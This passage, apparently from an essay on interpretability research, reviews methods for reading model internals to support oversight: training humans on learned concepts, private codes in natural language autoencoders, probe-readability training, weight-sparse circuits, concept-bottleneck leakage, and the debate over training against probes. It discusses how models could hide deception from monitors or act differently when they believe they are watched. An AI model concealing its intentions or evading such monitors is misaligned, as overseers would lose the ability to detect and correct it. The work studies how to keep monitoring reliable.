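Pierucci and colleagues note that familiar labels such as "self-preserving" or "deceptive" may correctly describe a model's behaviour even though the variables that produce it don't divide into those categories. Several unrelated mechanisms might lead to what people call deception, and a detector built on one of them would miss the others. A human concept might also fit well but take a lot of computation to work out from the network's variables, which is the mismatch that Christiano and colleagues worried about.

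The counting argument therefore doesn't show that the distinctions an overseer needs can't be put in terms a person understands. Someone could make a stronger case by finding a structure that clearly affects harmful behaviour in many situations and showing that the best available descriptions of it predict the behaviour much worse than the structure itself does.

### Concepts that people could learn

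When Pierucci and colleagues write that people have no adequate concept for something, they may mean that nobody has the concept yet or that nobody could ever acquire it. The difference matters because people can learn new concepts. Chess is a good place to study this because the program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It may therefore have learned patterns that even the best players don't know.

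Schut tried to extract such patterns and teach them to chess experts. The work had four steps: decide what a good explanation requires, locate a concept in the network, verify that it influences what the network does, and translate it into a form people can use. To locate concepts, Schut used convex optimisation, a type of mathematical search that can reliably find the best solution. Schut also applied filters meant to keep concepts that were teachable and new to people. Without the novelty filter, an expert might do well only because the pattern was already familiar.

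Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, then worked on puzzles that illustrated the concepts, before and after a learning period. Puzzles can convey a concept through examples, without anyone having to put it into words. Schut presents the study as an example of how interpretability can help bridge the gap between human and artificial understanding.

However, very few grandmasters took part and the study had no full control group. A player may do better on a second set of puzzles because of practice, familiarity with the format, or easier puzzles. To rule out these explanations, researchers could give a comparison group equally instructive positions that don't illustrate the concept, and randomize the order of the two puzzle sets.

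Chess is also a favourable case. Grandmasters have spent years learning to recognise patterns on a board, while nobody has comparable experience with activations. A strong chess program can show which move is best, so it is easy to tell whether a student has learned something useful, but there is no similar reference for checking what a language model has concluded.

For language models, an exam could ask people to predict what the model will do. In *Pando*, AI investigators saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs, and the same setup would work with people. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and give each group the same amount of time. The first would see only the decisions, the second would also see descriptions of the model's activations, and the third would see the decisions plus descriptions taken from unrelated inputs. The third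 group is needed because extra text might make people more careful or more confident even if it tells them nothing about the model. If the group with the real descriptions made the best predictions, the descriptions would have helped people understand the model, at least for inputs of that kind.

The same experiment could measure how long people take to learn an unfamiliar concept. If each person takes 20 hours, a team of ten needs 200 hours in total, which adds to the fixed amount of work the reader requires. The team might also have to start again with the next model. Pierucci and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether separately trained networks represent the world in the same way. If they don't, a concept learned from one network may be of little use for reading another.

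## Can models be trained so that their internals are cheap to read?

Developers could train a network so that a simple reader can extract the information inside it, instead of teaching people the network's concepts. This would increase the V-information available to a weak family of readers, much as sorting a telephone directory helps people look up names.

If a model is trained so that its internals are easy to read, most of the extra effort goes into training, which happens once per model, rather than into each reading. But the changes to training can also make the model less capable or slower to run, which affects everyone who uses it, including people who never look inside it.

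### A private code between two models

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested natural language autoencoders on small language models trained only on made-up stories. Each story filled in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so a program could check every claim in the autoencoders' descriptions. Dingeto read the activations at a point where the story had given the name, place and object but not the activity or ending.

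In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at a market carrying a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing "mirror" to another object made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on a false word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, but a paraphrase that still mentions a mirror would preserve this one.

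Dingeto tested whether such words had a private meaning by giving the same descriptions to an independent reconstructor, trained without this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the story with apparent codes, changing the stated word clearly affected the original reconstructor 53–89% of the time, but the independent one only 8–23% of the time. The independent reconstructor still responded to changes in true claims, so the difference wasn't simply due to poorer overall performance. Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. A safety team could run this test on its own NLA, but it would have to train a second reconstructor.

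### Training a model to keep chosen facts readable

Dingeto first tried to solve the problem without adding any outside facts to the model's training. One approach rewarded a public NLA's verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. This raised the reward but not the share of such claims. Another approach changed the model itself by moving its activations closer to their reconstructions. This deleted whatever the reconstructions left out, and even new probes couldn't recover it.

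The method that worked, called RECAP, attaches small linear probes to the model during training and adjusts the model and the probes together to minimise

L = L(text) + w · L(facts)

L(text) is the model's error in predicting the next token, L(facts) is the probes' error in predicting a chosen list of facts from the activations at one layer, and w sets how much the second error counts. The correct facts must come from outside the model, like the object in the story. The model might adapt to the particular probes it trained with, so Dingeto always measured the results with new ones.

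In the story experiment, a monitor compared the verbalizer's claims with probe readings and ignored readings with less than 90% confidence. With an ordinary model, the monitor could check 37% of 1,200 claims about names, places and objects. It caught 27 of the 733 false claims, with no false alarms. With a RECAP model, it could check all 1,200 claims, and none was false. These figures come from a single training run on one type of story.

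Language-modelling loss increased by only 0.001 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token is about 1% lower, on a geometric average.

Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights. The chosen facts were mainly whether particular words had appeared in the recent text:

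| Training | Added loss per token | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.77–0.80 |
| RECAP, 64 words | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| RECAP, 512 words | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

The loss for 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. The loss for 512 words means the correct token's probability fell by about 13–18%, though some of this drop may be because Dingeto gave the facts ten times as much weight in that run.

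Probes benefited more than human readers did. A new verbalizer trained on the RECAP model identified words in the text with 44–46% precision, compared with 6% on the ordinary model. A probe with the same recall had about 80% precision. A person reading the verbalizer's descriptions therefore still needs the probe to check them. The probe does this well, ranking correct words above incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model.

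The benefit covers only the chosen facts. For words that weren't on the list, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. The benefit also faded when Dingeto trained the model further without the extra error term, and most of it was gone within 250 steps. Applying the term at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit, so a developer would have to keep applying it through each later stage of training.

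A readable fact may also have little effect on what the model does. Changing the RECAP activations barely altered the model's behaviour, so the model may have stored the list of words mostly for the probes to read. A safety team might also lack labels for what the model suspects. If the team instead used labels for which transcripts really were tests, the extra error term might train the model to recognise tests better, which is the opposite of what the team wants.

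### Networks made mostly of zeros

RECAP makes particular facts readable but leaves the rest of the computation as hard to interpret as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to simplify the whole computation by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

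They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing every other part of the network at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task. Their search method is fast but doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, and they had to remove some unnecessary parts by hand.

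The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A person can follow this circuit completely, but Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three they studied in detail, which they had chosen because they looked simple, whereas anyone can see in a second which quotation mark the model chose. The extra effort makes it possible to predict mistakes. For example, another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar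 ability made the same mistake.

Language models can do some of the work of reading a network's internals. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights. They set one weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs describing what those places had in common. To test a description, they restored the weight only at the places the program identified. If the description is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover very little.

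In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed this test on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable short description. A successful description covers only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases. The method tries about 100 descriptions per weight, so a network with 20,000 nonzero weights would require testing about two million descriptions.

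The loss of efficiency is a bigger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

Enlarging a sparse model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits simpler. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. The sparsest had 90% of its weights set to zero, leaving roughly 42 million. It was larger but much less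 sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models.

A sparse model might still help people read an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with simple functions that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second example worked less well. The researchers suggest building such a sparse model only for a narrow subject such as deception, which would take far less computation than covering everything a frontier model does.

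### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, a design Koh and colleagues described in 2020, has two parts. The first predicts the values of a fixed list of named concepts, and the second makes a decision from those values alone. The model learns from examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the correct decision.

Suppose an email assistant had to decide whether to send a message using only two concepts, "the recipient is authorised" and "the message is a threat". An overseer could read both values in seconds, and could change one to see whether the decision changed. Of the three approaches, this one should be the easiest for a person to read, because the concepts are already in words and the decision can depend only on them.

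However, the values can contain more than their names suggest. Suppose the assistant gives "threat" a value of 0.02 for some messages and 0.03 for others. An overseer would take both to mean that the message is almost certainly harmless. But the second part of the model could send every message with 0.02 and hold back every message with 0.03, and the difference might record whether the assistant thinks anyone is watching. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

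I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the decision, c is the plain yes-or-no value of each concept and ĉ is the model's exact number. If every message counts as "not a threat" and the assistant sends half of them, c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the exact numbers settle the decision, the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit. The overseer would then have read the concept and learned nothing about why the assistant sent a message.

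Leakage can arise from ordinary training, without any intent to hide something. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that calculating a few concept values from an input preserves some of the input's other structure. Training the second part of the model to make accurate decisions then rewards it for using that structure. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the decision from leakage about other concepts. For example, a value labelled "authorised" might also carry information about threats. So even when the concept predictions are accurate, their labels may not describe all the information that reaches the second part.

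Rounding each value to 0 or 1 is an obvious remedy for leakage, but it discards the model's uncertainty, which may be useful. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also discusses earlier work suggesting that rounding doesn't always prevent leakage. Ten rounded values still have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model could use some of them to carry extra information.

Developers can also sacrifice readability for accuracy. If the list of concepts omits something the decision depends on, a model with a strict bottleneck will make mistakes. Some designs therefore represent each concept with several numbers instead of one, but according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these tend to leak more. Others let some information bypass the concepts, so an overseer who reads only the concepts can't see everything behind the decision.

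Much of the evidence on leakage comes from classifiers with a short list of labelled concepts, including tiny models that sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Sun and colleagues adapted the design to large language models in 2025. But a general assistant makes many kinds of decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could list every concept it needs and label enough examples of each.

### Training against a reader

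Leakage is one form of a more general objection to training models with readers. If a developer penalises a model whenever a reader detects deception, training could lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive or by making it represent deception in a way that the reader misses. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a short version of this objection from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need the reader to detect misbehaviour.

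Developers who train a model only on its outputs can still check its activations afterwards. If they also train on the activations, they may have no independent evidence left. Similarly, good marks in an exam don't show that students understand the subject if they practised on the same questions.

The objection is stronger against some of the three approaches than others. RECAP rewards a model for making facts readable and doesn't penalise any particular fact, so the model gains nothing by hiding one. It could still keep a readable copy of a fact and compute with something else. Forcing weights to be zero involves no reader, and the experiments that remove parts of a circuit test what the model uses. A concept bottleneck makes the model base its decisions on the readable values, but training for accuracy encourages it to put extra information in them.

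Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that it isn't obvious why measures based on outputs should be acceptable and those based on internals forbidden. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model thinking someone is watching. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a model might learn to behave better if that is easier than evading the tool that reads its internals. Nanda adds that no lie detector is yet trustworthy enough for developers to lose much if training against it made it unreliable.

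*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the objection on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful or dishonest text, then trained each model with a penalty for activations on the wrong side of the probes' thresholds. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models still produced harmful answers, as the objection predicts. However, a newly trained probe could still detect harmful text.

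When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, behaviour did improve. A 14-billion-weight model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. Newly trained probes also remained about as accurate as before:

| Property | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.88–0.89 | 0.85–0.90 |
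| Dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

This is encouraging, especially since Nanda had expected regularly updating the probe to be riskier than keeping it fixed, because updates would push the model to become hard to probe in general. But the new probes were tested on labelled text from the same collections as the training examples, so they show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text, not that it couldn't conceal its own intentions. The models trained against harmfulness also rarely refused outright. Some of their answers were garbled, and in one, the model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a recipe. The paper doesn't establish whether the results would hold under stronger training.

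A probe that stops working after training doesn't prove that the model learned to hide information. Jayabahu cites a probe whose AUROC was only 0.261 after reinforcement learning that had never used the probe. The probe may have been reading the expected answer instead of the truth, like the probes that Jayabahu trained only on trials with an ally.

Byrnes agrees with the objection for today's language models but thinks that a different design might avoid it. In his simplified picture of the brain, beliefs and desires are stored separately and learned in different ways. A reader could look at the beliefs and adjust the reward based on them. Because the reward would change only the desires, training would put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. But he later noted that if the system happened to form a deceptive plan that the reader missed, the reward could still teach it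 to repeat that plan. Language models don't have this separation, and someone responding to Byrnes pointed out that nobody knows whether developers could create it without making the models less capable.

A developer could train with one type of reader and reserve another for audits. Nanda notes that activation oracles might still work on a model that had learned to evade linear probes, but nobody has established how often training against one reader also makes others less reliable. Finding out requires tests on model organisms, repeated whenever the training method changes.
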